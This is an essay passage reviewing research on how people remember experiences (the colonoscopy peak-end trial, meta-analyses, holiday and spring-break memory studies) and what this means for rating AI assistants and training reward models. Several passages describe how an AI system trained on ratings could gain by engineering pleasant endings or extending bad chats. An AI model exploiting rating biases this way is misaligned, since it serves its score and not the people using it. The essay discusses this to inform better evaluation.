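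### The case for experience as remembered

The opposing view is that memories matter too, so a person can reasonably accept a slightly worse hour in exchange for a better memory of it. One argument for this view is that memories are themselves experiences and last much longer than the events they record. Kahneman tested this argument against a three-week trip to Antarctica, which he called the best holiday he had ever had. He estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes thinking about it over the following four years, and that looking through his 600 photographs would have added another hour. If the value of a memory lies in the pleasure of recalling it, an hour and a half of recollection can't outweigh three weeks of experience. Kahneman conceded that he might be less inclined to reminisce than most people.

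For the colonoscopy patients, the extended ending added about a minute of mild discomfort, but a slightly less unpleasant memory could spare someone a few minutes of dread before the next appointment. Someone who counts only lived moments could then approve of the extended ending, since dread is also a lived experience. The trial did not measure dread, so nobody knows whether any reduction in it outweighed the added discomfort.

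A deeper argument is that people care about their memories for reasons other than the pleasure of recalling them. In his talk, Kahneman asked his audience whether they would still choose the same next holiday if they knew that, at the end of it, all their photographs would be destroyed and a drug would make them forget the trip completely. Anyone who would switch was planning to go partly for the memory. According to LitCharts' summary of Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, many people would return to somewhere they had been happy, while others would not bother to go at all.

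Someone who would skip the holiday because they would not remember it gives up one or two weeks of pleasure. Judged only by experience as it is lived, this is as much a mistake as using the faulty toaster. But the choice may also show that this standard leaves out something people want from a holiday, such as having seen a place or shared it with someone.

The book also describes a painful operation during which the patient is awake, screaming and begging the surgeon to stop, and then takes a drug that erases the memory. Most people Kahneman asked were fairly indifferent to the prospect, as if the pain would happen to a stranger. The example has a partial parallel in the colonoscopy trial, where nearly nine in ten patients received midazolam, a sedative that also interferes with forming memories, though they remembered enough to rate the procedure.

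These answers are hard to reconcile with the toaster case. If forgotten shocks are bad for the amnesic man, forgotten surgery should be bad for the patient. A defender of lived experience can say that people who are unconcerned about the operation make the same mistake as the cold-water students, judging pain by how it is remembered. A defender of memory can reply that the toaster case is easy only because the reader looks at the man from outside. Kahneman's evidence is informal, and people who are calm about an imaginary operation might feel differently as a real one approached.

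Memories also guide later choices. Redelmeier and colleagues cite research in which about 20% of women who refused mammograms gave the pain of earlier ones as their only reason. Memory therefore matters on either view, because skipping an examination can lead to a great deal of suffering. But memory can be unreliable, as in Kahneman's example of a patient who has had two colonoscopies with different surgeons and chooses the surgeon who left the less bad memory, even though that surgeon may have caused more pain.

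Kahneman once treated retrospective judgments as flawed measurements of how happy people had been from moment to moment. In his chapter with Riis, he accepts that these judgments matter in their own right, because they shape decisions and people "care deeply about the narrative of their life". He and Riis still think that researchers should measure experience separately, and they offer no general rule for cases where the measures disagree.

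### Whether order matters to a life

Kahneman and Riis's remark about narrative leads to a philosophical objection to adding up moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman (1991) describes two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood and years of struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better even if the good and bad moments in each add up to the same total, which means that a sum of moments leaves something out.

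Velleman has stipulated that the totals are equal, so it doesn't help to reply that order matters only because it changes how events feel. Kahneman and Riis have a better reply. They imagine a 60-year-old woman about whom we know only that she was much happier in one of two decades, her thirties or her forties, than in the other. They see no compelling reason to care whether the happier decade came first.

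This example challenges the view that happiness is worth more when it comes later. Velleman's explanation, however, does not depend on timing alone. In passages quoted in MIT course notes, he argues that an event's place in the story of a life gives it a meaning beyond its effect on well-being at the time. Ten years of marital strife may be wasted, or they may become the foundation of a happy marriage. The strife is equally bad at the time in either case, but the happy marriage redeems it. Kahneman and Riis describe only the woman's two levels of happiness, with no story connecting them, so there is nothing for a later decade to redeem.

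This kind of argument gives little support to the extended colonoscopy. Leaving the tube still for a minute does not redeem the earlier pain. If the doctor finds and removes a dangerous polyp, the pain may come to seem worthwhile, but that is true with either ending. Velleman offers a reason to care how the parts of a life fit together, not a reason to give the last few minutes of a procedure extra weight because they came last.

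### What made the ending defensible

The trial deliberately extended the end of the colonoscopy, and the best reason for doing so was medical. Redelmeier and colleagues write that a 50-year-old has about a 5% chance of developing colorectal cancer by age 80, and that colonoscopy can prevent deaths only if people are willing to have it.

The case for the gentler ending has to depend mostly on its health benefit. Among patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, extending the procedure for nine people led to one extra return visit. The added minutes caused roughly 12 point-minutes of discomfort across all nine patients, while the extra colonoscopy caused nearly 100. If we judge a life by adding up how each moment feels, persuading someone to have another colonoscopy makes their life worse unless it improves their health.

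The trial counted return visits but not cancers or deaths. Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what each patient's doctor had advised and that some patients did not need a repeat procedure. A return visit also earned the physician a fee. The medical case for the extended ending is therefore plausible but unproven. Training a system on ratings alone would reward such an ending just as strongly even if it had no effect on anyone's health.

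Every patient in the trial gave written consent to take part, and the hospital's ethics committee approved the protocol. The intervention was brief, and the team detected no added medical risk. Each group had two complications.

### Whether it matters that patients did not know

The staff never told patients which group they were in or whether an intervention had begun. This is normal in a randomised trial, where people agree in advance not to know which treatment they will get. Less usually, the ethics committee also approved using the minute-by-minute pain ratings "to deflect attention" from the change in the ending.

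How much this matters depends on what the patients had agreed to. If they were told in the consent form that the doctor might leave the tube in slightly longer, they had accepted that possibility; if the form covered only the pain ratings, they had consented to being studied but not to the extra discomfort. Redelmeier and colleagues do not report what the form included about the ending.

Outside a trial, keeping the extended ending secret would be harder to justify. Patients rely largely on memory to decide whether to have a second colonoscopy, so a doctor who secretly improves that memory influences a decision that belongs to the patient. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say their findings weaken one argument against paternalism, that people know what is good for them, but they think the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better arguments against it.

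One can object that patients never had an accurate memory for the doctor to tamper with, since any ending would have influenced it. Patient A's examination happened to stop near its most painful point, which left him with an exaggerated impression of how painful it was. A gentler ending might have brought his memory closer to what he went through. This is a good argument for patients like him, but it does not apply to a patient whose pain had already faded, because the extra minute could only make that patient's memory too favourable.

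Doctors could avoid the problem by telling patients beforehand that they would like to leave the tube still for a minute, because people tend to remember the procedure as less unpleasant that way. Nobody in the trial tried this, so we don't know how many patients would agree, or whether the extra minute would still improve their memory of the procedure once they knew its purpose. Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence. People who could see every rating still favoured milder endings when they judged episodes one at a time, but almost never did when they chose directly between a long version and a short one.

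Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that physicians take special care to be gentle at the end of an unpleasant procedure, which is a more modest step than the intervention they tested. If a doctor does this without prolonging the procedure, the patient feels and remembers less pain, and the doctor has no reason to hide what they did.

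## How well the peak-end rule has held up

In the colonoscopy trial, patients' memories followed their average pain more closely than their worst or final pain. Later research has mostly found similar results. The length of an experience has little to do with how people rate it afterward, as the 1993 experiments suggested. But the evidence that people give special weight to the peak and the ending is weaker than the rule's fame suggests. Endings seem to matter most in short, unbroken, painful experiences, and very little when people look back on a day or a month.

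### A correlation of 0.58

Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. Retrospective ratings correlated .581 with peak and end (95% confidence interval .487 to .661), so peak and end accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. Duration had essentially no effect. Peak and end predicted ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or how much the experience varied, but no better than the average of all the moments.

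This last result matters because the peak, the end and the average are correlated. The average includes the worst and last moments, and neighbouring moments tend to be alike. Someone who has been in severe pain for most of an hour has probably had a very bad worst moment and probably still hurts at the end. Even if people weighed every minute equally, their ratings would therefore correlate with the peak and the end, so a high correlation doesn't show that people ignore the middle.

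One can estimate how much of the correlation arises this way from a study by Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* They had 1,889 people in Germany and Poland report how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, then asked how happy they were in general. These answers correlated .68 with the average of a person's reports. Going by the other correlations in the study, the midpoint between each person's happiest and last reports would correlate about .59 with the answers, almost exactly the figure in the meta-analysis, and about .72 with the average. If people had answered from the average alone, the peak-end midpoint would still have correlated with their answers at about

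$$0.68 \times 0.72 \approx 0.49$$

So most of that .59 correlation could have appeared without anyone giving the peak or the end special weight. But if people had answered from the peak-end midpoint alone, their answers would have correlated only about .43 with the average, far below the .68 that the study found.

None of these correlations shows how a rating would change if only the ending were different. A system that learns to engineer endings makes that kind of change, and a correlation that holds across ordinary experiences may fail once developers train a system to exploit it.

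### What a better ending is worth

A good ending can raise the peak-end average much more than the plain average. The user's six ratings of the long spreadsheet chat fell as low as −4 and ended on +3. If the last rating had been −3, the peak-end average would have been −3.5 instead of −0.5, a difference of three points, while the plain average would have been −2.7 instead of −1.7, a difference of one point. With sixty ratings instead of six, the same change to the last one would have moved the plain average by a tenth of a point and the peak-end average still by three points.

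Averaging also ranks the two spreadsheet chats correctly. The curt chat has a plain average of −1.3, so someone who judged by the average would prefer it to the long one.

Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, describe duration neglect as a sign that people average the parts of an experience instead of adding them up. But an average can also improve when someone adds more of a bad thing. The discomfort series 2-5-8 averages 5, while 2-5-8-4 averages 4.75, so averaging alone could lead people to judge the longer series as milder. An AI system trained on ratings formed this way could still get better ratings by extending a miserable chat with slightly less miserable conversation.

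The same ambiguity affects a well-known finding about whole lives. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi found that people rated an imaginary life as more desirable if it ended while it was very happy than if it continued for five more years that were pleasant but less happy. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. The peak-end rule could explain the effect, but so could a preference for higher average happiness, because the five extra years lower the average.

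An experimenter could separate the two accounts by adding a stretch that is milder than the old ending but worse than the average so far. For example, extending the series 2-5-8 to 2-5-8-6 raises its average discomfort from 5 to 5.25 but lowers its peak-end average from 8 to 7. The experimenter could also keep the moments the same and change only their order.

### A chocolate bar and a lollipop

In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that trick-or-treating children were happier with one chocolate bar than with the same bar followed by bubblegum. Similarly, students were happier with a great DVD alone than with a great one followed by an average one. These results extended the peak-end rule to small, brief pleasures.

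Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to repeat the trick-or-treat finding with many more people. They calculated that the original experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It found a very large effect, but small experiments that find large effects often overstate them.

Mah and Bernstein's three experiments included 988 people after exclusions. In the first two, each participant received a Mars bar, a lollipop, or both, one after the other. The third used toys, which for children aged 8 to 15 were three magnetic rocks and a wooden craft stick. Everyone used a seven-point scale of smiley faces to rate how they felt about what they received.

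| | Better gift alone | Lesser gift alone | Better, then lesser | Lesser, then better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets, ages 2 to 97 | 5.72 | 4.53 | 5.76 | 5.59 |
| Sweets, students | 6.02 | 5.08 | 5.90 | 5.68 |
| Toys, ages 8 to 15 | 6.04 | 3.70 | 5.50 | 5.46 |

The peak-end rule predicts that adding a lollipop after the Mars bar will lower the rating, but that giving the lollipop first will not, because the Mars bar is then both the peak and the end. Neither experiment with sweets showed this pattern. Plain averaging fails here too, since it predicts a rating of about 5.1 for both pairs in the first row. People seem to have rated the pair much as they rated the better gift.

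The toys come closer to supporting the rule. Children who got the stick after the rocks were about half a point less satisfied than those who got only the rocks, although chance could explain the difference. But the children who got the stick first were just as unimpressed, so the ending doesn't explain much. (Mah and Bernstein also tested children aged 3 to 7, who spoiled the comparison by liking a brown paper bag as much as a glass rock.)

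Mah and Bernstein also calculated how far the results should shift someone's beliefs. The first experiment favoured no effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. The toy experiment alone favoured a peak-end effect by about 2 to 1, but all three experiments together favoured no effect by nearly 8 to 1.

This is good evidence against the original finding, but it is less informative about longer experiences, such as a half-hour chat with an assistant. Participants rated being given the sweets, not eating them, and they did so immediately, so they had almost nothing to remember and no duration to neglect.

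Order seems to matter in some longer experiences. In an experiment with a music recital, listeners who heard the pieces in rising order of emotional intensity rated the recital as more emotionally intense overall than those who heard them in falling order. Either the ending or the upward trend could explain this, and the two are hard to separate in this experiment. Peaks and endings added little when predicting how listeners rated individual pieces, and ratings of the whole recital followed the average of the ratings listeners had given each piece.

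### Other reasons an ending might count

An ending can also influence a rating for reasons other than being last. Experimenters have reproduced results that fit the end effect and then found evidence that other processes, rather than position itself, were driving them.

Mah and Bernstein list several processes that could have produced the original result with sweets. A child who has just received a chocolate bar may get used to that standard and then find the bubblegum disappointing by comparison. The child may also expect the second gift to be as good as the first. Or people may like sequences that end well, which is a preference about order rather than a failure of memory.

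Scharbert and colleagues suggest another explanation for some end effects. Someone who finds it hard to summarise a month may instead rate it by their current mood, which is usually close to their mood at the end of the month. An end effect could then appear whether or not they remember the ending.

These explanations have different implications for when to ask for ratings. If a friendly goodbye raises ratings by putting users in a good mood, waiting until the evening to ask should weaken its effect. If a bad ending lowers ratings because it disappoints people, waiting may help less, since they may still remember the disappointment.

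### Holidays and ordinary days

An ordinary day is more varied than holding a hand in cold water, and nobody designs its ending. The peak-end rule has generally done poorly in tests on longer and more varied experiences. Mah and Bernstein cite two studies that found little or no effect, one by Rode, Rozin and Durlach on pleasurable meals and one by Kemp, Burt and Furneaux on memories of holidays.

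*Evaluating multiepisode events* (Miron-Shatz, 2009) reports the largest test of the rule on single days. Participants (810 in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark) reported how they had felt during each episode of the previous day and judged the day overall. The best predictor of this judgment was their average feeling across the episodes, weighted by duration. How the day had ended did not affect their judgments. An awful moment did, and a wonderful one sometimes did.

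However, people gave the episode ratings a day later, so these were also memories. If someone had already forgotten how dull the afternoon was, neither the episode ratings nor the overall judgment would reflect it. Going through the day episode by episode may also have encouraged people to average the episodes, because they were fresh in mind.

Miron-Shatz found that the best and worst moments mattered more for comparative judgments than for absolute ones. A rater comparing two chats may therefore give more weight to a single infuriating message than a rater scoring one chat on its own.

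### Four weeks of happiness

Scharbert and colleagues avoided day-old memories by asking people about their feelings at the time or within the past hour. Participants answered on a six-point scale, and the final data set contained 131,575 reports. At the end of the four weeks, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." The researchers also randomly assigned participants in three of the four samples either to report whether they had felt happy over the past four weeks or to estimate their average response to the happiness question during the study.

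The weights in the table show how strongly each answer depended on the average, the happiest single report and the last report when all three were in the same statistical model. A weight of .10 means a person one standard deviation higher on that measure gave an answer about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, with the other two held constant. The last two columns show how much of the variation in answers the average explained alone and how much all three explained together.

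| Question | Average | Happiest report | Last report | Explained by average alone | Explained by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | .52 | .13 | .14 | 46% | 48% |
| Happy over the past four weeks | .47 | .02 | .10 | 34% | 35% |
| Own average response | .67 | .01 | .04 | 55% | 55% |

The peak and the end both had a statistically reliable effect on the first answer, only the end did on the second, and neither did on the third. The reliable effects were small. For the question about the past four weeks, a last report one point higher went with an answer about a tenth of a point higher. Under a strict peak-end rule, the difference would be half a point. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because one tap on a six-point scale is a rough measure of how someone feels.

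The effects were also strongest for the question about how happy people are in general, which didn't ask about the four weeks. Someone whose life had recently improved could reasonably give the last few days extra weight when answering it. Scharbert and colleagues similarly argue that such effects may be sensible inferences rather than biases.

When Scharbert and colleagues used people's best and last weeks instead of single reports, the effects of peaks and endings were often larger. They warn that some of the larger effects may have come from overlap between the weekly averages and the average for the whole period. Each week is a quarter of that period, and the average for the happiest week correlated .89 with the average for all four, so "peak" is a loose term for it. The larger effects could also mean that people remember a very good week better than a very good moment.

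The wording of the question made more difference than the peak or the end. People's average reports explained 55% of the variation in their estimates of their own average response, but only 34% of the variation in their answers about the past four weeks. The questions were assigned at random, so differences between the people probably don't explain the gap. Reminding people of specific occasions when they had reported their feelings may have given them something definite to average. They had also answered the same question about their feelings dozens of times by then, so people who hadn't kept such a record might not do as well.

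Most of the participants were young women. The results for happiness did not fully apply to other feelings. Remembered anxiety depended more on the peak than on the end, and the end had no effect on remembered stress.

### Worst days and latest good days

Scharbert and colleagues note that earlier studies had also found that peaks and endings work differently for good and bad feelings. The clearest figures come from a study in which interviewers telephoned 1,812 American adults on seven consecutive evenings. Each evening, participants said how much of the time they had felt each good or bad feeling on a list. In the last call, they also answered the same questions about the whole week.

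The average of the seven days was by far the best predictor of what people said about the week. For good feelings, the last day had an additional weight of .22 and the best day had none. For bad feelings, the worst day had a weight of .21 and the last day had none. A smaller experiment, in which people reported on five days, showed a similar pattern, but its differences could have been due to chance.

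One explanation is that people remember bad experiences better than good ones. They remember the worst day of a week clearly but have trouble telling the good days apart, so they rely on the most recent good day. If so, a pleasant ending can improve people's memory of a pleasant week but has little effect on how they remember a terrible day earlier in a week.

The effect of the last day may be partly an artefact, because people described that day and the week in the same phone call. They may have carried their answers over from one set of questions to the other, or a good mood that evening may have influenced both. But this problem should also have affected answers about bad feelings, and the last day made no difference to those.

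The extra weight on the worst day made people remember more bad feelings than they had reported. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 4 (all of the time), they rated their bad feelings at 0.19 on average in the daily calls but at 0.36 when looking back on the week. Their ratings of good feelings were almost the same, at 2.74 and 2.77. Scharbert and colleagues also found that people remembered more anxiety and stress than they had reported, but their participants remembered more happiness too.

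### When endings matter most

The best evidence that changing an ending changes the memory still comes from unpleasant experiences that lasted seconds or minutes and were judged soon afterward. Pain may be important to the effect. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* points out that the classic demonstrations involved intense experiences such as ice water, endoscopy and labour, and the evidence from milder everyday episodes is weaker. In Alaybek and colleagues' meta-analysis, the peak-end correlation held up across the conditions they examined, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the correlation includes everything that peak and end share with the average.

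For the peak-end rule to hold, it probably matters less that an experience is short than that it is continuous. According to *Affective integration in climate change communication*, a paper on reactions to sequences of climate pictures, recent research suggests that peak and end effects become stronger as a sequence gets longer. This is plausible if more pictures are harder to keep in mind. Days and months are longer still, but their endings have little effect on how people rate them, perhaps because people can remember and rate the separate episodes one by one. Miron-Shatz suggests that the results for days may not apply to events unified by a common content, goal or emotion.

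The paper on Chinese medicine cites research in which peak and end predicted people's ratings after short delays but less well after longer ones. The change came somewhere between three and seven weeks. By then, people rely more on what they know about an event in general than on its details, so someone rating a beach holiday two months later may partly be rating their general idea of beach holidays.

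It is less clear whether endings count for more in unfamiliar experiences. Novelty affects which moments come to mind when people evaluate an experience, so a first-time patient might remember the last minute especially well, or just as plausibly the strange moment when the tube went in.

A half-hour support chat has one goal and no breaks, and users rate it within seconds of the last message. Its ending probably affects the rating, even though the feelings involved are milder than pain. If a company asks people how happy they have been with an assistant over the past month, a warm goodbye on the last day should hardly matter, but an afternoon of repeatedly getting the same wrong answer might.

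## Holidays remembered as better than they were

Peaks and endings affect how people weigh the parts of an experience, and when people rate it days or weeks later, their memory of those parts can change too. The best-known case is holidays, which travellers tend to remember as more enjoyable than they said at the time. This change can happen within a week. But people also remember some bad feelings as stronger than they were, and the size of the effect depends on the event and the person. This makes delayed ratings a risky way to compare two AI systems.

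### Three trips

Mitchell and colleagues surveyed three groups of people before, during and after a trip: a tour of Europe lasting just under two weeks, a five-day Thanksgiving break, and a three-week bicycle trip across California. All three groups expected to enjoy themselves more than they did, and later remembered enjoying themselves more than they had reported at the time.

The clearest figures are for the cyclists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vacation*, 5% expected to be disappointed, and 61% said during the trip that they were. As early as a week afterward, only 11% remembered having been disappointed. If the same people answered each time, at least four in five of those who had been disappointed no longer remembered it. The cyclists' memories were much closer to their expectations than to their reports during the trip.

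Forgetting may not explain all of this drop. The cyclists had many chances to report a disappointment over three weeks, and someone who was fed up on one wet afternoon could truthfully say later that the trip had not disappointed them. The gap in enjoyment is harder to explain this way, since it doesn't depend on counting everyone who was unhappy at any point.

*Wish you were here?* (Jarrett, 2011), a review of research on holidays, describes the travellers' reports during all three trips as generally positive. The travellers later remembered a fairly good time as a very good one, which is a smaller distortion than remembering a bad holiday as a good one.

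### Irritations that fade

The travellers' diaries suggest why the ratings rose. Mitchell and colleagues describe "a barrage of minor distractions" that people had not expected, that reduced their enjoyment during the trip, and that they did not remember afterward. A blister, for example, makes a walk less enjoyable while it hurts, but there is little reason to think about it later. During the trip, people also felt less in control and thought less well of themselves than they had expected to or later recalled.

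The fading affect bias, in which unpleasant feelings about an event fade faster than pleasant ones, could add to this. Walker and colleagues trace the evidence back to a 1932 study by Cason, in which people rated their feelings about emotional events from the past week and rated them again three weeks later. All the feelings had weakened, but the unpleasant ones had weakened more. In three later studies, people kept diaries and rated each event from −3 to +3 when it happened. They rated how the memory made them feel 3.5 months, a year or 4.5 years later, depending on the study. Pleasant and unpleasant events had started out equally intense, but the unpleasant ones lost more of their intensity.

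The diaries are important because most research on this bias relies instead on people's memories of how they first felt. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, note that researchers have usually asked people to recall how strong a feeling was at first and compared that with how strong it is today.

Even with good diaries, the fading affect bias differs from rosy retrospection, because the diary studies measured how a memory feels now. Walker and colleagues regard the fading as healthy coping rather than an error of memory. It affects a retrospective rating only if people partly judge the past by how they feel about it today. There is some evidence that they do. In *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens*, Bertan and Murphy cite research showing that current feelings about an event can bias people's recollection of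 their first reaction to it.

Pleasant feelings also fade, so the bias does not always raise a rating. Suppose a trip produced pleasant feelings of total strength $G$ and unpleasant feelings of total strength $B$, and the person rates it by the difference. If the pleasant feelings later lose a fraction $f_G$ of their strength and the unpleasant ones a fraction $f_B$, the rating changes by

$$\text{lift} = f_B B - f_G G$$

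Suppose pleasant feelings lose a tenth of their strength and unpleasant ones lose half (the real fractions will vary). The rating then rises only if the bad feelings were more than a fifth as strong as the good ones. A trip with no bad moments would get a slightly lower rating later, because it had only pleasant feelings to fade. Ratings would rise most for trips with plenty of trouble.

People don't seem to expect any of this. *Time heals all wounds?*, a paper on beliefs about how feelings fade, reports that participants expected bad feelings to outlast good ones, and a bad event to feel just as bad a week later. A rater with these beliefs is unlikely to correct for fading. If they no longer mind the airport queue, they may even wrongly conclude that it wasn't very annoying, because they think annoyance lasts.

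### Better and worse than it was

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, gave students handheld computers that beeped at seven random times a day throughout their spring break. At each beep, the students rated five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions from 0 to 6, and said how far they agreed with three statements, such as "I am satisfied with this break." They also answered the same questions about what they expected, once two weeks before leaving and once a few days before, and about what they remembered, once two to four days after the break and once four weeks after.

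Of the 46 students who took part, 41 provided usable data. Their trips lasted eight days on average, so a typical student heard more than fifty beeps.

The students remembered the break as more enjoyable overall than they had reported, and remembered stronger pleasant feelings. Both differences were at least 0.6 standard deviations, which would mean that roughly seven in ten students or more remembered a better holiday than they had recorded. But they also remembered stronger unpleasant feelings, by at least 0.5 standard deviations. They had also expected both kinds of feeling to be stronger than they reported.

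Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people rating a past holiday leave out the hours when they felt nothing much. People think of the beach and the parties when asked how joyful the holiday was, and of the sunburn when asked how irritating it was. If a student rated their joy at 5 on twenty beeps and at 1 on the other thirty-six, their average is about 2.4, but they will answer 5 if they remember only the joyful moments.

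The study can't rule out that students were least likely to answer a beep while dancing, swimming or arguing. If so, the record would miss the strongest feelings, both good and bad, and an accurate memory would look exaggerated.

Beliefs about spring break, though, seem to have influenced how the students remembered it. Those who expected more from the break tended to remember it more favourably, even after Wirtz and colleagues accounted for how it had felt at the time. People can use their general idea of spring break both to predict a trip and to fill gaps in their memory of one. This would also explain why the cyclists' memories so closely resembled their expectations.

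Bertan and Murphy describe similar results from the 2000 US presidential election. Four months later, supporters of George W. Bush recalled being happier in the days after the outcome than they had said at the time, while supporters of Al Gore recalled being less happy. Bertan and Murphy treat the first finding as rosy retrospection and the second as a possible case of the opposite bias. The belief that winning feels wonderful and losing feels terrible could account for both.

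People can also fill gaps in their memory with things that never happened. Jarrett describes an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues with 129 people who had been to Disneyland. Some of them saw an advertisement featuring Bugs Bunny and read another visitor's account of meeting him there. Of these, 36% said they had met him too, compared with 8.7% of those who saw ordinary material. Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros character, so none of them could have met him at Disneyland. Someone who reads other people's reviews before filling in a delayed questionnaire may be rating some of those people's experiences along with their own.

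### Wanting to go again

Five weeks after the break, Wirtz and colleagues asked the students whether they would take the same holiday again, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had enjoyed themselves more at the time were more willing to repeat the trip. But when the researchers put expected, actual and remembered enjoyment into one statistical model, only remembered enjoyment independently predicted the students' answers. Enjoyment at the time seemed to affect those answers only by affecting what the students remembered.

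Each student's momentary score averaged dozens of reports, making it more reliable than a single questionnaire, so noise in those scores does not explain this result. But the students gave the remembered rating used in the model only about a week before they said whether they would go again, and both times they were judging the whole trip, so those two answers had more in common with each other than with a report made during the trip. With 41 people, the model could also have missed a modest direct effect of the experience itself. The students also reported only whether they wanted to take the trip again, which takes less commitment than booking it.

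Wirtz and colleagues conclude that momentary ratings may measure experience better, while retrospective ratings may better predict choice. A company that wants customers to come back therefore has good reason to collect retrospective ratings, whether or not they reflect how the customers felt.

It is less clear whether the customers lose out. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that people may go on holiday partly because they spend longer enjoying the anticipation and the memories than they spend on the holiday itself. Kahneman's estimate that he spent little time recalling Antarctica fits poorly with this, although he didn't count anticipation. Mitchell also warned that people who keep remembering the past as better than it was may repeat its mistakes. George Loewenstein, a former climber, told the Association for Psychological Science that mountaineers go back partly because, although they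 know they were miserable, they can't remember how it felt to be cold, hungry and terrified.

### Who remembers what as better

Bertan and Murphy report that marathon runners remembered feeling better than they had said during the race, and that the gap grew over the next four weeks. But patients who had kidney stones broken up with shock waves rated their pain as worse a year later than they had on the day. The two groups were asked after different delays, and the events also differed. Both were painful, but the runners had chosen the race and probably felt proud of finishing it.

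A theory Mitchell and Thompson published in 1994 would predict something like this. According to the theory, rosy retrospection is more likely when an event is positive, when the person is involved in it and has some control over it, and when no important decision depends on it. Holidays fit this description unusually well, which makes them one of the best places to look for rosy retrospection.

Ordinary life fits this pattern less well: both the Americans who described their week by telephone and the participants in Scharbert and colleagues' study remembered more bad feelings than they had reported. Even on holiday, one bad moment can outweigh everything else. Ed Diener, who worked on the spring-break study, once left his wife alone in a seventh-floor hotel room in Cancun, and a stranger climbed in from the ledge. Diener guessed that the holiday had been 99% pleasant, but he never wanted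 to go back. His reaction fits Kemp and colleagues' finding, cited by Jarrett, that happiness on the most memorable day best predicts how people remember a holiday.

Some people are more prone to rosy memories than others. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 65 people who each recalled six intensely emotional events. The usual bias appeared among 46 of them, but among the 19 with signs of mild depression, pleasant and unpleasant feelings had faded equally. A second study with 337 students gave much the same result. These participants had to remember how strong their feelings had originally been, and depression might affect that memory too. According to *A Fading Affect Bias First*, anxiety and stress also tend to disrupt the bias, while talking about events with other people is associated with a stronger bias, especially if the listener joins in.

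Age and personality may also matter. Zurbriggen and colleagues (2021) had about 120 Swiss schoolchildren report their feelings at random moments during a school week and then recall the week. At around 12, the children remembered the week as better than they had reported. When the same children repeated the study at around 15, they remembered that week as worse than they had reported. Lay and colleagues (2016), who followed 179 adults for ten days, found that extraverts tended to have rosy memories and neurotic people gloomy ones.

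The evidence supports only a narrow claim, that people's overall ratings of mostly pleasant events they chose tend to improve within days or weeks. When asked about specific bad feelings, people often remember more of them than they reported at the time. Both happened with the spring-break students, who remembered a better holiday but also more irritation. Perhaps people base overall ratings more on how the memory feels now, and answers about irritation more on what they believe holidays are like, though nobody in these studies tested that directly.

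### Even and uneven lifts

A developer who asks for ratings a month after people have used an assistant will probably get a different average than one who asks during the conversation. That need not matter when comparing assistants. If memory adds half a point to every rating, the better assistant still scores higher. The formula for training a reward model uses only the difference between two scores, so an equal increase cancels out.

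Even if memory raises every rating by the same amount, the ratings can mislead. On a five-star scale, a half-star rise would turn ratings of 4.3 and 4.8 into 4.8 and 5, because 5 is the maximum, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.5 stars to 0.2. The inflated ratings would also make an assistant look better than it is to a developer deciding whether it is good enough to release.

If memory inflates pleasant and unpleasant feelings unequally, it can reverse which of two experiences seems better. For example, a steadily useful assistant might produce pleasant feelings of strength 3 and unpleasant feelings of strength 1, while an erratic one that alternately delights and exasperates people produces 5 and 3.5. The table shows the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings for each assistant, both at the time and as remembered under three invented assumptions about memory.

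| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rated at the time | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Later, if memory adds 0.5 to everything | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Later, if pleasant feelings fade by 10% and unpleasant ones by 50% | 2.2 | 2.75 |
| Later, if both kinds fade by 30% | 1.4 | 1.05 |

In the third row, the erratic assistant scores higher than the steady one, although people felt worse while using it. Its lift is 1.25 points, compared with 0.2 for the steady assistant, because it gave people more to forget. If these numbers are used as reward-model scores, the chance that a rater prefers the steady assistant falls from 62% to 37%.

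The last row resembles what Walker and colleagues found in people with mild depression. These users would still rank the assistants correctly, but they would rate both lower than other users would. If the steady assistant happened to serve more of these users, that alone would make it look worse.

Timing can cause the same kind of problem. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe can rate the recipe that evening, while someone who uses the assistant to plan a house move may not get a questionnaire for months. *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias* cites earlier research showing that the bias begins within 12 hours of an event, stays constant for three months and then grows. On that timeline, ratings collected after one week or eight would show about the same bias, but it would differ considerably between ratings collected within the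 hour and those collected the next year. Other things do change over those weeks, including how well peaks and endings predict the ratings, as *From Experience to Memory* notes.

A developer can deal with some of this by randomly assigning users to the two assistants and asking everyone for ratings after the same delay. Differences in mood, age and timing should then be about equal between the two groups. But random assignment can't prevent the reversal in the third row, because the assistants themselves cause the unequal lifts in that case. If Mitchell and Thompson are right about control, ratings might also rise more over the delay for an assistant that leaves people in charge than for one that takes over, even if people felt the same about both at the time.

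Training on the later ratings would also change which improvements are rewarded most. With the fading rates in the third row, adding a point of pleasure raises the delayed rating by 0.9, while removing a point of irritation raises it by only 0.5. The two changes would have been worth the same to the person while using the assistant.

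## Choices remembered as wiser than they were

Decisions can seem better in memory because of choice-supportive bias, in which people credit the option they picked with good features of the option they rejected. The bias also appears when someone else chooses for them, if they believe the choice was made in their interest. A person who follows an AI system's recommendation is in roughly this position. Choosing something also makes people like it a little more, although early experiments overstated this effect.

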